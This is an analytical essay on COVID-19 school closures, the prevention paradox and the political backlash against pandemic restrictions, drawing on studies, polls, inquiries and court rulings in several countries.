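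The evidence on mental health is more mixed than the public debate suggests. A survey for England's National Health Service found that about one child in nine had a probable mental disorder in 2017 and one in six in July 2020. By then children had been through both a lockdown and a school closure, each of which involved fear and isolation, so the survey cannot show which did the harm. The rate had not fallen back by 2023, when schools had been open for two years.

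In the United States, however, Hansen, Sabia and Schaller (2022) found that teenage suicides fell when schools closed in March 2020 and rose by 12 to 18% where schools returned to in-person teaching. Teenage suicides there also drop every summer. School itself distresses some children, and bullying may be part of the reason. Closures therefore did not harm every child's mental health, though this is no argument for keeping schools shut.

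### What closures did to the virus

The harm done by school closures would be easier to accept if they had prevented many deaths. Children were rarely in danger from COVID-19, so nearly all the benefit had to come from protecting the adults around them.

In April 2021, van de Werfhorst wrote that interventions such as closing schools had been shown to reduce the spread of the virus, citing a single study. Early studies found large effects. For example, Auger and colleagues (2020), in *JAMA*, associated closures in American states with a 62% relative fall per week in new cases. But all fifty states closed their schools within about ten days in March 2020, so it is difficult to separate the effect of school closures from that of other measures, as it is in Flaxman and colleagues' model of Europe.

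Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa (2021) studied Japan, where municipalities decided for themselves whether to follow the government's request to close schools in spring 2020. They matched municipalities that closed their schools with similar ones that did not, and found no evidence that closing reduced the number of cases. Japan had few infections at the time and a population that was already careful, so there may have been little spread for closures to prevent. The result applies less well to London or New York in March 2020.

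Isphording, Lipfert and Pestel (2021) compared German states whose summer holidays ended on different dates. When pupils went back to school in the summer of 2020, with hygiene rules in force and infections low, cases did not rise compared with states still on holiday.

The most informative study is Swedish. Vlachos, Hertegård and Svaleryd (2021) made use of the line between Sweden's open lower schools and its remote upper secondary schools in the spring of 2020. With national registers, they compared parents whose youngest child was just below the line with parents whose youngest was just above it. Both groups lived in the same towns under the same rules. They also compared teachers at the two kinds of school. By the summer, they had found the following (an odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference):

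- For parents, having a child at an open school raised the odds of a confirmed infection by 17% (odds ratio 1.17, range 1.03 to 1.32).
- Teachers at open schools had twice the odds of infection of those teaching online (2.01, range 1.52 to 2.67).
- The teachers' partners had 29% higher odds (1.29, range 1.00 to 1.67).

Keeping schools open added only a small risk for parents. If, for illustration, 5 in every 1,000 parents would have had a confirmed infection with schools closed, fewer than one more per 1,000 would have had one with schools open. The added risk for teachers was large enough to contradict the claim, common among critics of closures, that schools hardly spread the virus at all. Vlachos and colleagues conclude that keeping schools open had little effect on transmission in society as a whole, but that teachers needed better protection.

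Even this study probably misses some of the infections that began in open schools, because they could spread to the whole town, including the parents of older pupils, and a comparison between two groups in the same town cannot detect an effect on both. The pupils on either side of the line were teenagers, who spread the virus more readily than small children, so the case for closing primary schools is presumably weaker than the figures suggest.

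Closures probably reduced infections somewhat, with larger reductions when the virus was widespread, when pupils were older and when schools took no precautions. A moderate reduction can matter if it brings the reproduction number below 1. That was the argument for closing England's schools in January 2021, when the Alpha variant was filling hospitals and vaccination had just begun. The argument is much weaker for American districts that stayed remote through the autumn of 2020 regardless of local infection rates.

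### What officials could have known by the summer of 2020

None of these studies existed in March 2020. Pandemic plans assumed influenza, which children spread very effectively, and nobody yet knew that the new virus was different. Closing schools for some weeks was a reasonable precaution, and calling it a blunder because of later findings is hindsight bias.

By the summer, governments knew much more about the risks of opening schools. Denmark had reopened its schools to younger children in mid-April without a visible rise in infections. In July, the Swedish and Finnish public health agencies compared Sweden, which had kept its primary schools open, with Finland, which had closed them, and found no measurable difference in confirmed cases among children. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised in June that every plan for the autumn should start from the goal of having pupils physically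 in school.

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Israel fully reopened its schools in May, and an outbreak at one Jerusalem secondary school infected 153 pupils and 25 staff within weeks. Classes were crowded, and pupils had been allowed to take off their masks during a heatwave. A cautious official could have concluded that secondary schools needed precautions and perhaps smaller classes, but the outbreak was weaker grounds for keeping eight-year-olds at home until the following spring.

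The costs were also predictable before anyone measured them. Education ministries knew which pupils had no desk or laptop. According to CRAE, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions found that many of the harms to children were foreseeable and could have been mitigated. The case against closures is therefore stronger for each month after the summer of 2020, and stronger still after early 2021, when teachers in many American states could get vaccinated while their schools were still teaching online.

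### Who changed their minds

Norway's leaders were among the first to question their school closures. In May 2020, Camilla Stoltenberg, head of the country's public health institute, said that Norway could perhaps have had the same results without closing schools. Prime Minister Erna Solberg said on television that the closures had perhaps been unnecessary and that she had probably made many of her decisions that spring out of fear. Schools had reopened by then, but the admission came early enough that it could still influence what the government did next.

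Germany's change of mind is better known and came much later. Karl Lauterbach, an epidemiologist by training, had been one of the country's most prominent advocates of strict measures before he became health minister in December 2021. In January 2023 he said that keeping schools and nurseries closed for so long had been a mistake, and explained that people had not known enough at the time. That excuse is reasonable for the spring of 2020 but weaker for the following winter, when German schools closed again even though evidence from Denmark, Sweden and Germany itself over the summer had been available for months.

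Boris Johnson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in October 2025 that the rules had probably gone too far for children, and that it might have been possible to exempt them. He also said that he had hated the idea of closing schools at the time. The three politicians said that the closures had harmed children too much for what they achieved, or that they had lasted too long. None said that the closures had achieved nothing. These admissions are weak evidence about the closures, since a politician has reasons to agree with voters who have already made up their minds.

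### The UK Inquiry's module on children

Module 8 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry covers children and young people. It held hearings from 29 September to 23 October 2025, and its report is due in 2027, according to the inquiry's *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule* (2026). The module has so far published evidence but no findings.

The largest source of evidence is a study that interviewed 600 people aged 9 to 22. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Life changed so quickly* (2025) describes it as the biggest interview study of children by any British public inquiry. The Inquiry's *“Profound” impacts and “life-changing” effects* (2025) introduces a second source, a collection of accounts from parents, carers, professionals and people aged 18 to 25. When its hearings opened, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that the pandemic had made it hard for children to make and keep friends, and that their lives had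 moved online very quickly. One child described crying with happiness when a grandmother was allowed to visit and got into bed with the children.

Test scores don't measure any of this, and a cost-benefit analysis that counts only lost lessons and future earnings will omit it. But interviews cannot show how common an experience was, and the grandmother was absent because of rules on household visits, which would have applied even if schools had stayed open.

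As CRAE notes, the Inquiry's earlier report on political decisions recommends that ministers in England have a legal duty to assess how a decision would affect children's rights. Ministers could still close schools, but they would first have to write down what harm they expected and why they thought it worth accepting.

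## Whether averted harm makes a threat look exaggerated

Some defenders of the restrictions think the backlash rests partly on a mistake. They argue that the restrictions kept deaths down, and that people then took the low death toll as evidence that the virus had never been very dangerous. This mistake, in which a threat looks exaggerated because its harm was averted, is usually called the prevention paradox or preparedness paradox. The explanation works only where people's precautions did avert harm, so anyone who relies on it has to show that first.

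### Older meanings of the term

"Prevention paradox" originally meant that a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering little to each person in it. Hundreds of people must wear seat belts, for example, to prevent one death. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew on heart disease to make this argument in *Strategy of prevention* (1981). Stephen John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, explains that Rose often preferred reducing the small risks of many people to reducing the large risks of a few.

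Rose's paradox can arise even when no one is mistaken. A healthy 25-year-old who stayed at home in 2020 probably gained very little from it herself. She could know this and still accept that the virus was killing older people. If she resented the restrictions, her complaint was about who bore the burden, and evidence that the restrictions saved lives would not fully answer it.

The prevention paradox is also easy to confuse with a self-defeating prophecy, a forecast that prompts people to prevent what it predicts. The paradox concerns how people interpret the outcome afterwards. A forecast can be self-defeating without misleading anyone if everyone understands that the warning prompted the precautions. The Imperial College projection of 2.2 million American deaths was conditional on the country taking no measures, so a lower toll with measures in place neither refutes nor confirms it.

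In 1949 General Omar Bradley used the phrase "preparedness paradox" for a different problem: a country needs costly forces to be ready for war, but could bankrupt itself by paying for them.

### Germany in April 2020

The virologist Christian Drosten did much to link the term to COVID-19. He directed virology at the Charité hospital in Berlin and had become the German government's go-to expert on the virus, according to Spinney's introduction to her Guardian interview with him (*Christian Drosten*, 2020). By 20 April, about half as many Germans were falling ill as at the peak a month earlier, and people were calling for looser restrictions, according to *Corona Virus Update* (2020), a blog that summarised Drosten's podcast.

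CodeBlue, a Malaysian health news site, quoted the interview at length the next day. Drosten said German intensive care units were half empty because Germany had begun testing early and widely and had brought the reproduction number below 1. "Now, what I call the 'prevention paradox' has set in," he said. People claimed Germany had overreacted. In his view, they saw hospitals coping and did not understand why their shops had to shut, because they looked only at Germany and not at New York or Spain. About 1,000 people had attended the latest weekly protest in Berlin, and Drosten was receiving death threats.

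Heilpraxisnet's *Leere Krankenhäuser trotz Pandemie* describes social media videos of quiet German hospitals, which some viewers took as evidence that there was no pandemic. This is an extreme case of the prevention paradox, though some wards were empty because hospitals had postponed planned operations to free beds.

Drosten's comparison with New York and Spain is a good answer to anyone who thought the virus was harmless, but it is weaker against a shopkeeper who accepted the danger and doubted that shops had to close. New York and Spain also had lockdowns, so they show what the virus could do once it had spread widely, not what would have happened in Germany if shops had stayed open. Drosten himself gave much of the credit to testing, which can be done without closing shops.

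Not all the hostility towards him came from the paradox. He said the messages that kept him awake came from parents worried about their children's future. The editor of the tabloid Bild accused him of using "questionable methods" in a study, according to Medical Xpress (2020). People can have either concern without believing that the threat was imaginary.

### How far belief should fall

Some loss of belief in a threat is reasonable when the harm doesn't appear. Suppose a threat is 50% likely to be real and people take measures against it. Suppose also that the chance of low harm is

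- 0.95 if the threat was a false alarm,
- 0.9 if it was real and the measures worked,
- 0.05 if it was real and the measures failed.

Let *q* be the chance that the measures work against a real threat. The chance of low harm given a real threat is then 0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*). Because the threat was as likely to be real as not, Bayes' rule gives

belief in the threat after low harm = [0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)] ÷ [0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.95]

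If *q* is 0.6, the chance of low harm given a real threat is 0.56, and belief that the threat is real should fall to about 37% (0.56 ÷ 1.51).

| Chance that the measures work | Belief in the threat before | Belief after low harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 60% | 50% | 37% |
| 0% | 50% | 5% |

If the measures were certain to work, low harm was almost equally likely whether or not the threat was real, so it tells us almost nothing about the threat. If the measures were certain to do nothing, low harm is strong evidence of a false alarm. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the threat is real, and puts the chance that the measures would work (*q*) at 60%, is right to drop to about 37%. It is a mistake to drop to 5% while granting that the measures may well have worked. Defenders of the measures make the opposite mistake if they also put *q* at 60% but stay at 50%.

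Low harm should also change what people think about the measures. With *q* at 60%, after low harm there is a 63% chance that the threat was a false alarm, a 36% chance that it was real and the measures stopped it, and a 1% chance that it was real and the measures failed to stop it. So where deaths stayed low, the hardest view to defend is that the virus was dangerous there and nothing people did about it mattered.

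For COVID-19, 50% is too low a starting point. By April 2020, anyone who followed the news from Lombardy or New York had very strong evidence that the virus was dangerous. Someone who started out 99% sure of the danger should still be about 98% sure if the measures had a 60% chance of working, and 84% sure even if the measures certainly did nothing. Half-empty German hospitals should therefore have barely changed informed opinion about the virus.

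In the example, "the measures" are a single thing, but much of the change in behaviour in 2020 was voluntary. It is more likely that everything people did averted many deaths than that the legal orders alone did. The paradox is therefore a better defence of the belief that the virus was dangerous than of any particular order.

### Hindsight, outcomes and luck

Psychologists have studied several errors that could produce the paradox, mostly in settings unrelated to pandemics. In Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment on hindsight, people read an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance. Others, who had read that the British won but were asked to answer as if they did not know, put the chance at well over half.

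Someone who knows that few people died in Germany that spring may likewise feel that this was always likely, and that officials should have foreseen it. Fischhoff's participants judged a distant war they knew little about, so the bias may be weaker or stronger for events people lived through and have argued about since.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which students rated other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from its result. In the first experiment, which had 15 medical cases, almost half the students rated a decision as better when the treatment succeeded than when it failed. Most of the rest gave both versions the same rating.

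The paradox depends on what people think would have happened without the restrictions, which a good outcome alone doesn't show. Outcome bias should lead people to credit a government that kept deaths low, but Baron and Hershey also found that students rated a gamble as better thought out when the option the person had turned down ended badly. An experimenter can reveal how the rejected option would have turned out, but in a pandemic people have to imagine it. People who think an open Germany would have looked like New York will approve of the restrictions, while those who think Germany would have looked much the same without them will see only the harm they did.

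Research on near misses shows how people ignore hidden danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft. Participants rated him about as highly when the mission survived through luck as when nothing went wrong. Foam debris struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the strike that doomed Columbia in 2003, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Each safe return could look like evidence that the foam was harmless.

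*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) shows that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more cautious. However, the paper defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, whereas the prevention paradox concerns good outcomes that depended on effort. The experiments support the general idea that people infer safety from a lucky result, but they don't show what matters most here, that people fail to give credit for precautions.

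### Voters and disasters

Evidence from elections addresses that question more directly. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with county records of damage from storms, floods and other disasters. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings. Where the federal government spent more on relief after a disaster, the president's party gained votes. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

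Yet preparedness seems to have been good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $7 figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. Both figures are also averages, so the next project a government funds could be worth less. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

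Healy and Malhotra list the prevention paradox among the possible explanations for this, since voters cannot observe the damage a levee prevented. But another of their results suggests that voters may simply have liked receiving money. Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, had no detectable effect either, although anyone can see whether a road is clear. The study is therefore good evidence that politicians get little reward for prevention, but weak evidence that this is because its benefits are invisible.

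Hartmann (2023) tested the explanation more directly in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*. He interviewed 810 people in 36 flood-prone villages in southern Malawi and asked each to choose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament. The candidates varied at random in how much effort they had put into flood preparedness and relief, and in what each had achieved. Respondents valued effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But when told that a preparedness plan had limited the flood damage, they valued that about as much as a candidate's donation of relief money to the village.

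The villagers therefore doubted that prevention would work but had no general dislike of it, and their doubt mattered less once they knew the result. In the terms of the probability example, they had a low *q*. Respondents who saw more cases of successful preparation during the interview also seemed to give later candidates more credit for it, though Hartmann calls this evidence only suggestive. Real voters don't get a card stating how much damage a plan prevented, and after a pandemic the people who could tell them are often the officials whose decisions are in question.

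American voters may also be more sympathetic to prevention than politicians assume. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research that suggests this. The finding is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's results, since people may not reward at elections what they favour in principle.

### Tests during the pandemic

The best evidence on how people judged the threat of COVID-19 partly suggests the opposite, that lockdown made the threat look more serious. *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support* (Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 212 people in the UK in June 2020 and 150 of them again in December. It asked whether they agreed with several statements, such as that COVID-19 must be serious because other illnesses do not lead to lockdowns. Average agreement was 3.0 in June and 2.6 in December,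 on a scale from −5 to +5. People who agreed more also supported the lockdown more, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.70.

If these answers are right, a strict response made the threat look larger, at least while it was in force. The prevention paradox might still appear after the restrictions end, when people have only the death toll to judge by. But the statements encouraged agreement, and people who already feared the virus may have approved of both the statements and the lockdown. Britain had also had many deaths by June 2020, so it was a poor place to test whether a low death toll misleads people.

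The same survey has some bearing on Rose's paradox. Support for the lockdown increased with how dangerous people thought the virus was for the country, but not with how dangerous they thought it was for themselves and those close to them. The small benefit to each person, which Rose saw as an obstacle to prevention, does not seem to have decided their views.

A German survey of 570 people fits the prevention paradox better. In *Experience and Health-Related Behavior in Times of the Corona Crisis in Germany*, the number of precautions people reported and how severe they thought the pandemic was both fell from the third week of the study. But there are other possible explanations, since the danger to an individual does fall when infections fall, and people get tired of precautions. Neither survey ran a direct test, which would give some people good evidence about what would have happened without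 the measures, give others only the death toll, and ask both groups how dangerous the virus had been.

### The Year 2000 bug

Many older computer systems stored years as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs beforehand, and very little went wrong. Some people think the repairs prevented a disaster, while others think little would have gone wrong without them.

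Martyn Thomas, who led consulting teams that worked on the problem, firmly holds the first view. According to *Y2K*, a blog summary of one of his talks, his best evidence comes from organisations that moved their clocks forward as a test. In 1997 Chrysler did this at an assembly plant, and the security system locked everyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, and the reactor shut down. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired.

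Some systems did fail. Visa found that about 10% of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Thomas counts 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States around the date itself. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, although the cause was a faulty repair rather than an unrepaired system.

Sceptics point out that countries that prepared little, usually naming Italy, Russia and South Korea, also had few problems. Thomas replies that late starters benefited from everyone else's work, because suppliers had corrected the software they sold around the world and better tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies. This is plausible for standard products, but less so for programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself, which nobody abroad would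 have repaired. The fairest test would be a careful count of how many of those programs failed in the countries that did little. The lack of serious trouble in those countries is evidence against predictions of a general collapse, unless such programs were rare or someone had quietly repaired them.

The clock tests show that the bug was real, but a reactor that shuts itself down is an expensive nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Even if the repairs prevented many failures, some organisations might still have saved money by waiting to see what broke. Thomas himself accepts that some suppliers forced customers into upgrades they did not need. The prevention paradox is a good reply to people who say there was no bug, but it cannot show that every repair was worth the money.

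### An argument that could excuse anything

The main objection to the prevention paradox is that it can excuse any overreaction, even closing every park in response to a harmless cold. Someone can say the measures worked if few people die and that they were too weak or too late if many do, so no result could count against the measures.

This objection is right about how people often use the idea. In the probability example, they are in effect setting *q* at 100% after seeing the result, which makes low harm almost worthless as evidence. Voters also have reason to be suspicious. Hartmann describes a formal model by Gailmard and Patty in which politicians know more than voters about the need for prevention, and corrupt ones can profit from spending on it. Voters in the model reasonably treat such spending as a bad sign. Few people think officials closed schools for money, but those officials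 have reputations to protect, so their assurances that the closures worked are weak evidence.

The objection shows that *q* has to come from something other than the low death toll and the word of the people in charge, not that the paradox never happens. One source is places that faced the same threat and did less about it, though they are rarely clean comparisons because infections cross borders, as repaired software did. Sweden comes closest to a clean comparison for stay-at-home orders, and its high death toll in 2020 is evidence that the virus was not mild.

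Partial failures also help show whether a threat was real. If it was a false alarm, little should happen where protection was late or had gaps. In England's care homes, however, the virus kept spreading during the first lockdown. Most of Germany's excess deaths came in later waves, after Drosten's interview, so the half-empty wards of April 2020 were not a sign that the virus was harmless.

A third source is a check on how the harm was expected to happen. Germany had reported 5,976 deaths by late April 2020, or about 72 per million people. If, for illustration, 1% of the population had caught the virus by then, it was killing about 0.7% of those it infected. If half had caught it, the figure was about 0.014%. Blood tests on a random sample could distinguish these cases, which have the same death toll. In the first case, an unchecked epidemic could still have killed a great many people, while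 in the second, half the danger had already passed and had proved small. The available estimates for Europe that spring were far closer to the first case.

Blood tests can show that the danger was real and that most people had not yet caught the virus, but they cannot show why so few had. Estimating how much any one order contributed requires comparisons like those in the earlier sections. For school closures, those comparisons found a fairly small effect on infections in the wider community. Defenders who attribute the dislike of long closures to the prevention paradox are therefore assuming a larger benefit than the best studies found.

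### How much of the backlash it explains

The paradox is a poor explanation of the backlash as a whole, because in most of the world the harm did appear. After more than a million COVID-19 deaths in the United States, few Americans could have thought that nothing had happened. Some people denied that the virus had caused those deaths, but the paradox does not explain disbelief in a visible harm.

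Most of the complaints are also about the response to the virus rather than how dangerous it was. Macedo and Lee object to the harm the restrictions caused, how officials treated dissent and who bore the burden. Parents object to lost schooling. Foad and colleagues' respondents supported most of the restrictions but, on average, judged that the damage to individuals and society outweighed the benefits. People can hold all these views while believing that the virus was very dangerous. Children were at low risk whether or not schools closed, so critics who point this out are not mistaking averted harm for the absence of a threat.

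The paradox fits best where deaths stayed low, as in Germany in the spring of 2020 or in New Zealand. But some of the anger that New Zealand's Royal Commission heard was about how slowly restrictions were lifted, and people could be angry about that while still thinking the early lockdowns were necessary.

Averted harm may also explain more within large countries than between them. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 death rate in four north-eastern American states was about seven times the rate in the rest of the country. Most of the other states also had stay-at-home orders, so tens of millions of people saw closed businesses and very few deaths. Some probably concluded that the danger was exaggerated, and others that it was real but somewhere else. The second conclusion was often correct at the time, though the orders may still have been useful if they delayed the virus's arrival.

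If the backlash arose mainly because preventing deaths made the virus seem less dangerous, then among people who lived under similar restrictions, anger should be greatest where the fewest died. Researchers can test this with opinion data if the survey questions distinguish the belief that the virus was not dangerous from the belief that the restrictions did too much harm.

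## How large and lasting the political backlash is

A minority of people in the United States, Britain and Germany think the restrictions went too far. But most Republicans in the United States think so, and Republican legislators have changed the law in more than half the states. The backlash therefore looks much larger in state law than in national polls.

### Opinion on the restrictions

*5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 9,593 American adults from October 2024. In the survey, 44% said restrictions on public activity in their area had been about right, 38% wanted fewer and 18% wanted more. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 62% wanted fewer, compared with 15% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. 55% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats said schools in their area had stayed closed too long.

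An American poll by YouGov in March 2025 seems to show much more support for the restrictions than Pew's survey. In it, 71% said it had been right to require people to work from home where possible, 70% said the same about social distancing, and 68% about masks in indoor public places. Much of the difference comes from the wording. Pew asked how much restriction there should have been, while YouGov asked whether particular measures, milder than a stay-at-home order, had been right. In Pew's survey, a combined 62% wanted at least as many restrictions as there were, which is not far below YouGov's figures. Neither question captures well the views of people who supported the rules in April 2020 but opposed them a year later, and theirs may be the most common complaint.

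More Britons think their government was not strict enough during the pandemic than think it was too strict. According to YouGov's *While the public say the Conservatives handled the pandemic badly*, a poll for the fifth anniversary of the first lockdown, 35% thought the government had not been strict enough, 33% thought it had the balance about right and 22% thought it had been too strict. Most British voters do not share Boris Johnson's doubts, as 71% said the national lockdowns were right and two thirds said closing schools was right, including 61% of people who had school-age children at the time. Of nine policies, the only one that more people called wrong than right was Eat Out to Help Out, a subsidy for restaurant meals that encouraged people to mix.

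In the same poll, 56% of Britons said the government had handled the pandemic badly, but that figure is a poor measure of the backlash against lockdowns. Only 32% of those critics thought the government had been too strict, while 45% thought it had not been strict enough. So only about 18% of the public (0.56 × 0.32) both disapproved of the government's handling and thought it too strict.

YouGov's *Do you think the UK government's initial response to COVID‑19 was too* (2025) found in November 2025 that 63% of 7,507 British adults thought the initial response had been too slow and 6% thought it too quick. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had published its verdict of "too little, too late" the day before, which probably raised the first figure somewhat but is unlikely to explain a ratio of ten to one.

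In *Ein Blick zurück nach vorn*, Schrupp (2025) cites regular German polling from August 2020 to October 2022 in which about 60% of people called the measures "just right". The rest were evenly split between wanting tougher rules and wanting looser ones. She argues that opponents, though only about a fifth of the population, were loud enough to shape how the public saw the whole debate. Support was less steady than her average suggests. In January 2022, infratest dimap found that 31% of Germans thought the rules were not strict enough, half as many as a month earlier, while 25% thought they were excessive. Between the two polls, governments had adjusted the rules and the milder Omicron variant had begun to spread.

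Austria had a larger share of critics. APA's *Corona-Regierungsmaßnahmen werden zunehmend kritisch gesehen* reports a panel survey from during the pandemic in which 36% of respondents thought the measures too strong or too extreme and 28% thought they did not go far enough. Only 18% still considered them effective. Respondents were living under restrictions at the time, and their views may have softened or hardened since.

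In a Lowy Institute poll in March 2021, 95% of Australians said their country had handled the outbreak very or fairly well. That was before the long lockdowns in Sydney and Melbourne later that year. The national inquiry later found that trust had eroded, which suggests the figure would be much lower now.

### Trust in scientists and health officials

In April 2020, 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public interest. Tyson and colleagues report that this had fallen to 73% by October 2023, mainly because the share among Republicans dropped from 85% to 61%.

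How serious the loss of confidence in scientists looks depends on the baseline. By October 2024 confidence had risen slightly to 76%, the same as Pew's figure for 2016. But it was still about ten points below the 86% that Pew's *Trust and Mistrust in Americans' Views of Scientific Experts* (2019) reported for January 2019, shortly before the pandemic. The gap between the parties had not closed. Parmet's *Reflections and Revisionism* cites research on a forty-year decline in Americans' trust in institutions, including medicine and public health. Lockdowns can't have started that decline, though they may have sped it up for one party.

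Republicans lost faith in public health officials faster than Democrats did. The share of Republicans who rated officials' work excellent or good fell by 58 points between the spring of 2020 and the start of 2022. When Pew asked for a retrospective rating in October 2024, 35% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats gave a positive one. If the two questions are comparable, Republican opinion stopped falling in 2022 and has since recovered slightly.

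Since then, trust has fallen among Democrats too. KFF, a health research group, found that the share of Americans who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information about vaccines dropped from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in the autumn of 2025. Democrats accounted for much of the later decline, which followed the new administration's changes to the agency. The fall in trust in the CDC since 2020 therefore combines two reactions with opposite causes, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to lockdowns.

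### Laws and court rulings

Republican legislators began to limit emergency health powers within a year of the first orders. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed such laws by September 2021, and the *Washington Post* counted at least 30 by March 2023, nearly all with Republican legislatures. States have kept legislating since. In April 2025, Idaho adopted a law that stops businesses, schools and government bodies from requiring most medical interventions, including vaccines.

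The state laws differ more than a count of them suggests. Some let a government do what it did before if elected representatives agree. Pennsylvania's voters approved a constitutional amendment in May 2021 that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Ohio's legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Even New York's Democratic legislature withdrew the special powers it had given Andrew Cuomo. Such limits are close to the time limits and parliamentary scrutiny that the UK Inquiry recommends, and someone who thought the 2020 lockdowns were right could vote for them. Laws like Idaho's rule out a measure whatever the danger. Florida's 2021 law is somewhere in between. Under it, local emergency orders lapse after seven days unless local governments extend them, and they can't be extended beyond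 42 days.

State courts also intervened. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020. In October, Michigan's supreme court found that the 1945 law behind many of the governor's orders was unconstitutional. Both decisions were four to three.

During the pandemic, the US Supreme Court went from deferring to officials on restrictions to being suspicious of them. In July 2020 it declined to help a Nevada church that objected to the reopening of casinos, but in November it blocked New York's limits on worship by five votes to four. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the two decisions, so the change owes more to an appointment than to public opinion. The Court later ended the CDC's ban on evictions. It then held that the Biden administration lacked authority to make large employers require either vaccination or masks and tests, as Parmet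 recounts. These last two rulings didn't concern lockdowns, but they narrow what a federal agency can do in the next emergency without a new law from Congress.

Courts elsewhere were divided. Spain's constitutional court ruled by a single vote in July 2021 that the government had used the wrong emergency procedure for its first lockdown. Germany's constitutional court upheld the federal restrictions of April 2021, including curfews and school closures, but recognised for the first time that children have a right to schooling. After the Freedom Party, which had opposed the restrictions, entered the government of Lower Austria, the Austrian state set up a fund in 2023 that repaid COVID-19 fines, among other things. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, cited his country's long lockdown when he announced in February 2025 that the country would leave the World Health Organization.

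### Who holds office now

The Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., long a leading opponent of vaccines, as health secretary in February 2025. In March it confirmed Jay Bhattacharya, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration, as director of the National Institutes of Health. Francis Collins had called him "fringe" while holding that post. Macedo and Lee had urged Bhattacharya's appointment. He also became acting head of the CDC in February 2026. Martin Kulldorff, another of the declaration's three authors, joined the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025. Parmet concludes that the declaration's proponents "prevailed".

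Critics of the COVID-19 response gained office, but they then changed mainly vaccine policy. In May 2025 Kennedy ended the recommendation that healthy children and healthy pregnant women get a COVID-19 vaccine. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee, which opened a seat for Kulldorff, and in August his department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. None of this affects a governor's power to close schools or order people to stay at home, because that power belongs to the states. Opponents of lockdowns and opponents of vaccines overlap, but a person can easily oppose lockdowns and support vaccines, or the reverse. In 2020 Bhattacharya objected to lockdowns, and the declaration relied on protecting vulnerable people, for whom a vaccine is the best protection available.

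The appointments are also weak evidence of what most Americans think. Kennedy had run for president before endorsing Donald Trump in August 2024. A candidate in a close election can gain from rewarding a small, committed group even if its views are unpopular, as long as other voters don't base their votes on those views.

The argument over responsibility continues. Mai (2026), in *Aufarbeitung der Covid-19-Pandemie*, reports that Anthony Fauci refused in July to answer a Senate committee's questions about his role, at a hearing described in the headline as political theatre. That month, members of a commission in the German state of Brandenburg disagreed over its interim findings, according to ntv's *Corona-Krise* (2026). Lauterbach told the federal commission in March that Germany had come through the pandemic relatively well, and that in early 2022 it had been within four days of running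 out of intensive care beds, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Enquete-Kommission zur Aufarbeitung* (2026). German voters are less interested in the argument than their politicians are. Schrupp cites a December 2024 poll in Rhineland-Palatinate in which only 38% thought an intensive examination of pandemic policy was necessary.

### Vaccination and willingness to comply

People can express an opinion without acting on it, so behaviour is a better sign of how deep the distrust goes. In the autumn of 2024, 81% of Republicans said they would probably not get the updated COVID-19 vaccine, while 62% of Democrats had already got it or planned to. Among those aged 65 and over, for whom the vaccine matters most, 70% of Republicans did not expect to get it.

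Distrust may also have spread to older vaccines, which would be more worrying. Support for requiring vaccines for children in public schools fell by 12 points between 2019 and 2023, almost entirely among Republicans, although large majorities still thought that the benefits of the measles vaccine outweighed its risks. The share of American children starting school with both measles doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, so the share without both doses rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.5%.

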